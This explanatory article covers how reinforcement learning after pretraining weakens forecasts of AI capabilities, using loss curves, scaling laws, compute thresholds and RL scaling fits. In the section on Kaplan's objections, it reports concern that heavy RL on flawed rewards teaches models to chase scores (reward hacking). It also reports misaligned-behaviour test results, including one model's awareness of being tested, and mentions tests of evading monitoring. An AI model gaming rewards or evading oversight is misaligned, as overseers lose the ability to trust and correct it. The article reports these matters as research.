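# How reinforcement learning after pretraining affects the prediction of when AI capabilities appear

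## How AI capabilities are forecast and where reinforcement learning enters

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Forecasts usually concern large language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece and, with suitable tools, can also write software or operate a computer. Developers use these forecasts to plan expensive training runs. Governments and safety researchers use them to judge how long they have to prepare for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help.

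For several years, developers trained each generation of models with far more computation ("compute") than the last, and forecasters could use a simple formula to estimate roughly how much better the models would get at predicting text. Useful abilities improved more or less in step. Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training by trial and reward that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. RL can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without making it any better at predicting text. Forecasters therefore need to know which kinds of prediction are still reliable, and how reliable they are.

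### Predicting text, then practising on problems

A developer who wants a model that solves mathematics problems starts with pretraining. The model processes a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The larger of the two models described in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) was trained on 30 trillion tokens in this way, 27 trillion of them in a text-only phase.

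Developers track the result with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that they kept out of training. For a held-out text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token $x_i$ that really came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token that it predicted with certainty adds nothing, so lower is better. Perplexity, $e^L$, is the same quantity on another scale.

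Because the pretraining data includes textbooks and worked solutions, the pretrained model can already write something that resembles a solution and is sometimes correct. Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, builds on those occasional successes. It often starts with a short phase in which the model imitates good examples. In the reinforcement learning (RL) phase that follows, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

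Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran this stage on about 53,000 maths problems. In each round their model received 48 problems and wrote 16 attempts at each, with room for about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before the solution. The reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can check the answers and no human has to judge them. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the average of its group. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training shifts the model toward the right attempts and away from the wrong ones. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. To test whether the model also improved on problems it had not trained on, Khatri and colleagues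 set 1,000 aside and measured the share of correct attempts on them every 100 training steps.

The same procedure works wherever a program can score the outcome. For software, the score can come from tests that the finished code must pass. Researchers call a set of tasks, together with its tools and scoring rule, an RL environment. Building one can take a lot of labour. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, trainers have to reproduce almost every step a user might take (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

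RL is nearly useless on a model that almost never succeeds, so it becomes worthwhile only once pretraining has raised the success rate. The essay *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* compares the two methods on a question with a one-token answer, which the model gets right with probability $p$. Pretraining reveals the answer, which conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits of information. RL reveals only whether the model's guess was right, which conveys at most $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. When the chance of success is one in 100,000, pretraining conveys about 17 bits and RL about 0.0002. At even odds, both convey one bit. In practice the comparison is worse for RL, since a model may write tens of thousands of tokens to receive a single reward.

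### How effort moved to reinforcement learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calls 2018 to 2023 "the era of pre-training scaling". OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used ten times as much as GPT-4, but it disappointed many observers and was soon retired. Its successor, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article attributes the decrease to the time it takes to build data centres and to researchers' discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance than bigger pretraining runs.

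RL was the most important of those cheaper ways, and at first it used little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold rise in RL compute between OpenAI's first two generations of reasoning models, o1 and o3, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. When RL is only a few percent of total compute, it can grow tenfold without straining the budget much, but a second tenfold increase from R1-Zero's level would take it well past pretraining compute.

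At least one developer has since reported spending more compute on post-training than on pretraining. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it did so for its coding model Composer 1.5, which it built by running RL twenty times further on the same pretrained model as before. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 and built on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Cursor says 85% of the compute went to RL and other additional training. Both are specialised coding models. No comparable public figure seems to exist for a general-purpose model from one of the leading labs, whose share could be much lower. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure measures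 one supplier's projects rather than compute, but it also suggests that RL is becoming a larger part of training.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute by stopping pretraining at different points and using the rest for RL. When total compute was small, putting nearly all of it into pretraining worked best, because RL could not make up for a weak starting model. As total compute grew, the best split moved toward RL, which suggests why developers shifted toward RL when they did. This result holds for success on a single attempt. When the model had 16 attempts and needed only one success (pass@16), extra pretraining could still improve results more than extra RL.

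The move was not permanent, either. OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, and the commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* finds that they show almost no pretraining progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. Forecasters now have to track both pretraining and reinforcement learning, since each can speed up or stall separately.

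### From spending to a date

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, offers a deliberately simplified picture of AI development: build a large computer, pretrain a model on it, then draw out the model's latent abilities with prompting, fine-tuning or RL. A forecast of timing needs a measurement and a calendar as well, which gives the following chain:

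spending and compute → pretraining loss → ability after post-training → benchmark score → calendar date

Spending is the easiest part to observe. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a company's total spending does not show how large its next model will be. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. RL further weakens the link between spending and model size, because chips running RL are not available for pretraining. For example, a forecaster who extended the trend of earlier GPT models would have expected GPT-5 to use about $10^{27}$ operations of pretraining, which was far too high.

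Developers use a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, to predict the loss a model will reach with a given pretraining budget. They need to update the formula regularly as methods improve. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold each year. RL doesn't affect the predicted loss because developers measure loss on the pretrained model, before RL.

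Reinforcement learning (RL) enters at the next step, from loss to ability. Cursor reports that Composer 1.5 is clearly better at programming than Composer 1, most of all on hard tasks, although both share one pretrained model and therefore one pretraining loss. Xiaomi reports that its larger *MiMo-V2.6* model went from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, during a single RL run that cost $2.6 million. Pachocki concedes more generally that step-by-step written reasoning, which RL trains, brings "a drastic increase in capabilities" without changing perplexity. Redwood Research lists other improvements that can raise practical performance without lowering the loss, including the choice of training data and the software around the model.

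Forecasters usually observe an ability through a benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of tasks. The score depends partly on how the testers run the model, including how much compute it may spend on each answer, which tools it has, and how many attempts count. When Cursor compared Composer 1.5 with rival models on one public benchmark, the Anthropic models ran inside Anthropic's own agent software, the OpenAI models inside OpenAI's, and Composer inside a third program. After RL, a gain in score may also overstate the gain in ability, because the model may have practised on tasks much like those in the test. Scale AI's head of RL environments told Kantrowitz that skills learned through RL carry over to new situations to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations".

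Forecasters usually predict when a capability will appear by plotting the best score so far against time and extending the line. The two main measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number per model, and the time horizon, which the research organisation METR tracks. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024, and notes that both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and RL. But OpenAI didn't release the first version of its reasoning model o1 until September 2024, so either the estimated date of the ECI acceleration is too early or something besides RL contributed.

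### Four things one may try to predict

People who disagree about whether AI progress is predictable are often thinking of different predictions, such as the loss of a planned model, its benchmark score, the date when the best models anywhere will cross a threshold, or which ability will appear next. RL can make one of these forecasts unreliable without affecting another.

Loss is the safest quantity to forecast for a planned model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the RL stage and can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. RL does not undermine that use, but with RL, an accurate loss forecast predicts less of what the finished model will do.

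Reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining makes a planned model's score particularly hard to predict. Before 2024, a forecaster could estimate loss from compute, then an approximate score from loss. Now the forecaster also needs to know how much RL the developer will run, on which tasks, and with what recipe, and developers seldom publish all of that. The developer is in a better position to forecast, since Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of an RL run and used it to predict the later part.

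The date a capability appears depends on the best model from any developer, so one lab's disappointing model may not affect the trend. Redwood Research observed in May 2025 that METR's time-horizon trend had stayed surprisingly smooth even though the source of the gains had probably shifted. A forecaster who ignored loss and extended that trend would have been only slightly less accurate for knowing nothing about RL. But the trend may not continue. Redwood Research guessed that o3's RL run already used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies then had room for perhaps 30 times more. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the total supply of chips, and progress might slow.

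Predicting which ability comes next is the hardest of the four. Researchers call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. OpenAI uses the word for abilities that appear as loss falls, and Pachocki expects more of them, "transformative" ones, when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on the company's own data. He says he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. RL makes some abilities easier to predict, since a developer that builds hundreds of accounting environments presumably expects its model to be good at accounting. This is much less help to outsiders who cannot see the list of environments. The definition of emergence also fits RL poorly, because Composer 1.5 improved while its pretrained model stayed the same size.

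## What pretraining loss does and does not predict

As developers spend more compute on pretraining, loss falls along a regular curve:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

$C$ is the compute spent on pretraining, counted in arithmetic operations, and $L(C)$ is the loss the model reaches. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because even a perfect predictor could not be certain of the next word. The positive constants $a$ and $b$ determine how much loss remains above $L_\infty$ and how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Subtracting $L_\infty$ from the loss and taking logarithms gives a straight line, $\log(L-L_\infty)=\log a-b\log C$. A developer can therefore train several small models, fit the three constants, and extend the line to the compute budget of a large one.

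Returns on compute diminish steeply. If $b$ were 0.1, halving the gap between the loss and its floor would take $2^{1/b}=2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as much compute. The constants hold only for one combination of data and network design.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known use of the formula is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own source code, which it had kept out of the training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained in the same way with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, without using partial results from the large run. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

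They also tried to forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The researchers found that, for a set of problems $P$,

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))]=\alpha\,C^{-k},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over the problems and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. The logarithm makes early progress visible. A model that goes from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 improves as much on this scale as a model that goes from one in ten to ten in ten, although its ordinary score is still close to zero.

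The method works only if every small model solves each problem at least occasionally, since otherwise nobody can estimate the pass rate. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4's training ended, it registered predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Most predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a separate task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

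The forecast didn't have to account for much post-training. GPT-4 went through reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the reward, but OpenAI found that the pretrained model and the finished one did about equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. A forecaster in 2023 could therefore predict loss from compute and scores from loss without accounting for RL.

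Even without RL, pretraining loss predicts ability best when models share the same text source, tokenizer and architecture. Du (2024) found that such models performed equally well on a range of tasks when they had the same loss, even if they differed in size and amount of training text. On some tasks, though, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. Someone who had seen only models with losses above that level could have predicted the next model's loss precisely and still failed to predict the new ability.

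### What the published loss curves show

Developers rarely publish their losses, so outsiders could not check how well loss tracked ability in the leading models until November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI again measured loss on its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that "groundbreaking results" on open mathematics problems began with a model whose loss was about 0.76.

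*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, and the range in which Pachocki expects new "transformative" abilities begins at 0.70. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, but in almost three years at the earlier one. A power law fitted to the older recipes could not have predicted the acceleration, which Pachocki attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research.

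Some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. The blog thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token carries more information, so an equally good model has a higher loss per token. Without a correction, the flat stretch after GPT-4 would look flatter than it was.

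Kaplan answered in December with Anthropic's own curve. The most detailed account of the charts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also gives each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. These are the models with which Kaplan argues that loss and ability have come apart:

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
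| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so Claude's lower numbers do not mean that Claude predicts text better. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the loss curves can be compared. Comparing the AECI scores also requires some care, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

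The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. Part of that gain came from the longer reasoning that RL taught the later models to use. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a forecaster who ranked the four models by their exact losses would have got the order of their scores wrong.

Pretraining loss was a good guide to which Claude model was stronger between June and November 2026. 机器之心 lists the loss and AECI score of seven models from this period, four of them released. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and an unreleased model from November had 0.225 and 186.3. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss had the higher score. The exception was an internal model from August, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. It is unclear how much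 of the improvement lower loss caused, since Anthropic was presumably improving its post-training over the same months. Experiments with chess-playing models have also linked pretraining loss to results after RL, so the Sonnet figures don't mean that a better pretrained model has stopped being useful.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". GPT-4.5 fits this description because it had a better loss and a higher score than GPT-4o, while o1 and o3 show how much more RL could add. A forecaster can therefore reasonably use predicted loss to estimate the least a planned model will do, assuming competent post-training, but the most it will do depends on the RL.

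The two measures also sped up at different times. Epoch AI dates the ECI acceleration to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. RL could explain that gap. The loss accelerated almost two years later, and METR found no comparable acceleration in ECI. RL doesn't obviously explain why a much faster fall in loss would leave the capability trend unchanged. METR researchers have since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The hypothesis appears in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Nobody yet has a reliable rate for converting a fall in loss into points of capability.

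### Whether loss should set a shared limit

Pachocki and Kaplan published their figures as part of an argument about slowing AI development. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

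Pretraining loss is useful partly because other tests quickly stop being informative. It would make little sense to give GPT-2 most modern benchmarks, and GPT-4 got nearly perfect scores on the benchmarks of GPT-2's time, but Pachocki can use loss to compare models across many generations. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins. It may even give some warning of abilities that no test covers yet, since in Pachocki's account surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction.

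That warning would be vague because, as Pachocki acknowledges, nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi adds that loss may have fallen as performance in mathematics rose simply because everything about the models was improving.

The warning is even harder to interpret because the floor $L_\infty$ is unknown. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. That is about 11% of the loss it could still remove if the floor is 0.20, but about 38% if the floor is 0.60. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence near the floor, so equal drops in loss on the chart may reflect unequal gains in ability.

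Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss. The main objection, which follows from the table above, is that a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure once a limit depends on it. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Each change can make the reported loss look worse without weakening the model after RL. A developer would lose almost no revenue by doing this, because customers do not pay for low loss. By contrast, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it to look weak on a broad capability score. Published loss curves would also become less trustworthy for forecasters, just as governments and competitors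 began to rely on them.

The remaining objection to capping pretraining is that developers could instead run far more RL on a smaller pretrained model, or move some next-token prediction into the RL stage. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments and heavy training on a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score. As evidence, Kaplan compares four recent Claude models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. According to 机器之心, Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. The comparison also varies the size of the pretrained model rather than the amount of RL, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

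The two scientists disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had already said that loss misses some gains, is difficult to compare between developers and isn't directly linked to any useful task. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score measured after RL, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both want to avoid AI systems improving their successors without human oversight. Kaplan also accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is one reason OpenAI worries about pretraining in particular.

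Comparing developers is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable. For other developers, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, suggests bits per byte:

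$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L\times\text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2\times\text{number of bytes}}.$$

Dividing the total loss by the length of the text, rather than by the number of tokens, gives a result that doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. To compare their models, developers would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

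Forecasters outside the labs usually know neither the loss nor the recipe, and many start from an estimate of training compute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, often far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the company clarified that this total includes RL. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than extra compute has.

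Outside estimates had been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of models from prices and hardware, had guessed in a reply to backslashN that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about $3\times10^{26}$ operations. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the hardware estimate, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. Nesov also points out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than $10^{26}$ operations.

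A forecaster who believes that a model needed four times as much compute as it did will conclude that the next advance has to wait for larger data centres, and will probably predict it too late. Compute does still limit progress. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. But he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in one run.

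Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that planned rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China also largely assumed that larger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to help decide which models count as frontier models and carry safety duties. If some of the strongest models fall below that threshold, a rule based on compute alone will miss them.

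Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$ FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants rules to account for what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

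A lower threshold would help only for a while. If the compute needed to reach a given loss keeps falling threefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has estimated, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take $10^{25}$ in about two years. RL may shorten that period for a given level of ability. backslashN worries about international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took $3\times10^{26}$ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take $10^{26}$.

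### Pricing post-training in units of compute

If post-training adds ability that loss does not capture, one remedy is to convert the addition into pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a conversion in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a pretrained model used compute $C$, and that some technique then raises its score to $S$. If the same kind of model would have needed compute $C'$ to reach $S$ without the technique, then

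$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

If a technique improves a score as much as using five times the training compute would, its gain is 5. A forecaster could then multiply a model's actual training compute by the gain and keep using the old relationship between compute and ability.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos collected estimates for more than a dozen techniques, many from Davidson and colleagues. The estimates vary widely by task. Showing a model a few solved examples improved performance as much as using about 26 times the compute on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, more than 200 times on two other tasks, and at most twice on six. OpenAI's InstructGPT method, which trained a model on human demonstrations and preferences, matched the gain from more than 3,900 times the compute for following instructions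 but gave no gain on many standard language tests. Lifland and colleagues reduced this to 30 for an "average task", which they admit involves a lot of guesswork.

Combining techniques is harder still, because many of them do overlapping work. Lifland and colleagues sorted the techniques into five types, ranked the types by their gains $C_0$ to $C_4$, and gave each successive type less weight:

$$\text{total gain}=C_0\times C_1^{M}\times C_2^{M^2}\times C_3^{M^3}\times C_4^{M^4}.$$

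Lifland and colleagues set $M$ at 0.6, largely by judgement, and found that the total had grown about tenfold a year. The total depends heavily on $M$. With the last gains in their table (169, 161, 45, 44 and 16), an $M$ of 0.6 gives a total of about 45,000. An $M$ of 0.3 would give about 1,200, and an $M$ of 1, which treats the types as fully independent, would give more than 800 million. They call their estimates very rough and conclude that forecasting these gains would require new experiments.

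The AECI figures give a rough, more recent estimate of RL's effect. The reasoning model o1 has the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but outscores GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining. The post-training that separates o1 from GPT-4o therefore raised the score at least as much as GPT-4.5's extra pretraining compute did. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's compute. If it was similar to GPT-4's, the gain on this index was equivalent to at least a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The gain could be very different on a single benchmark.

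A gain measured on one model also may not apply to the next. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements to training help large models more than small ones. In an invented example, a network design saves only 10% at $10^{20}$ operations but makes training four times as efficient at $10^{25}$. If RL behaves similarly, small experiments will underestimate what it adds to a large model.

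Lifland and colleagues also counted a technique as a post-training enhancement only if its one-time cost was at most 10% of the cost of the original training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL was within this limit, but the additional training of Cursor's Composer 2.5 exceeded it, since it took most of that model's compute. At that scale, a fixed multiplier is of little use, because the gain depends on how much RL the developer runs.

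## Predicting a reinforcement learning run from its early part

Because the gain from reinforcement learning (RL) depends on how much of it a developer runs, a forecaster needs to know how much each extra unit of RL compute will add to a score. RL is harder to describe with a formula than pretraining, partly because the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves, while pretraining text stays the same. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which deals with game-playing agents, reports that earlier researchers who fitted scaling laws to RL mostly did not test their predictions. Khatri and colleagues did test such predictions for language models, on a large scale.

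### An S-shaped curve

Their formula gives the pass rate, the average share of correct attempts on held-out problems, after an amount $C$ of RL compute:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start of RL. $A$ is the RL ceiling, the pass rate that the recipe would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that point. On a logarithmic compute scale, the pass rate rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Far above $C_{\text{mid}}$, the curve is almost identical to a power law, the type of formula that developers use for pretraining loss, so the two differ mainly in the earlier part of a run.

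In an invented run, $R_0=0.20$, $A=0.61$, $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}000$ GPU-hours and $B=1$. (A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.) After 2,000 GPU-hours the model has made half of its possible gain of 0.41, so its pass rate is 0.405. After 8,000 it is $0.20+0.41/1.25=0.528$, and after 32,000 it is 0.586. A forecaster with only the first two measurements would see that quadrupling the compute added 0.123. If they assumed the pass rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, they would add another 0.123 for the next quadrupling and predict 0.651, which is above the ceiling of 0.61.

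Choosing an S-curve instead doesn't fully solve the problem. A curve with a ceiling of 0.80, a midpoint of about 5,900 GPU-hours and a $B$ of about 0.61 passes through the same two points:

| GPU-hours | S-curve with ceiling 0.61 | S-curve with ceiling 0.80 | Straight line in log compute |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 8,000 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| 32,000 | 0.586 | 0.642 | 0.651 |
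| 128,000 | 0.604 | 0.720 | 0.774 |

More frequent measurements would help only a little. At 4,000 GPU-hours the three curves are still within 0.01 of one another, a difference that noise could easily hide. Early data may therefore not show where the gains stop. Real runs have the same problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that an S-curve and a straight line were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range.

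### Forecasting the second half of a run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their experiments. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) for between 3,500 and 16,000 GPU-hours, and the largest took 100,000. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. That period covers roughly one pass through the training problems, and the reward rises fast and almost in a straight line before it settles onto the S-curve. To fit the rest, they paired every ceiling from 0.45 to 0.80, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 possible midpoints, found the best $B$ for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest total squared error.

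For the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The measured pass rates followed the extension closely. The fitted ceiling was 0.645 with or without the first 5,000 GPU-hours, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data did much worse. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem on every attempt, or 0.74 without the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token. There, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the course of the run up to 45,000.

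These forecasts were easier than the number of GPU-hours suggests. The fitted midpoint of the largest run was 10,909 GPU-hours and its $B$ was 1.70. By the formula, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. For Scout the corresponding figures are 90% and 98%. The forecasts therefore covered the flat end of each curve, where repeating the last measured score would also have come fairly close. The fit was still useful because, unlike the power law, it showed that little improvement remained. But a developer who wants to predict the ceiling from the first tenth of a run has a harder problem, more like the invented example.

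Random variation between runs also limits the precision of these estimates. When the researchers ran the same recipe three times, the estimated ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences smaller than 0.02 as noise.

### Different recipes have different ceilings

A fitted curve applies to one pretrained model, one set of problems and one training recipe. Even a seemingly minor change to the recipe can make the curve useless. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, some chips generate the model's attempts and others update the model, using different software. Small rounding differences cause the two programs to assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training rule uses the ratio of those probabilities, so the errors distort the updates. When the researchers computed the network's last layer at higher numerical precision (32 bits), the estimated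 ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A perfect fit to the first version would have underestimated the second version's ceiling by nine percentage points, even though the model, the problems and the reward were the same.

The gain from this fix varies between training runs, so forecasters can't add nine points for every developer that makes it. The researchers later combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed each one in turn to test its effect. Without the higher precision, the 8-billion-parameter model still reached about the same ceiling, presumably because other parts of the recipe already protected it from the rounding errors, but the fix helped again on Scout.

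Other changes make a run look worse at first and better later. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt, instead of 14,000, raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,300. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the run with shorter attempts had made about 70% of its eventual gain, and the run with longer attempts only about 12%. A developer comparing the two runs then would probably have chosen the recipe with the lower ceiling. Using more problems in each training step had a similar effect. The method of rescaling rewards within a batch mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

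The pretrained model mattered more than any of these settings. Scout's ceiling was 0.71, and it outperformed the smaller model using a sixth of the RL compute.

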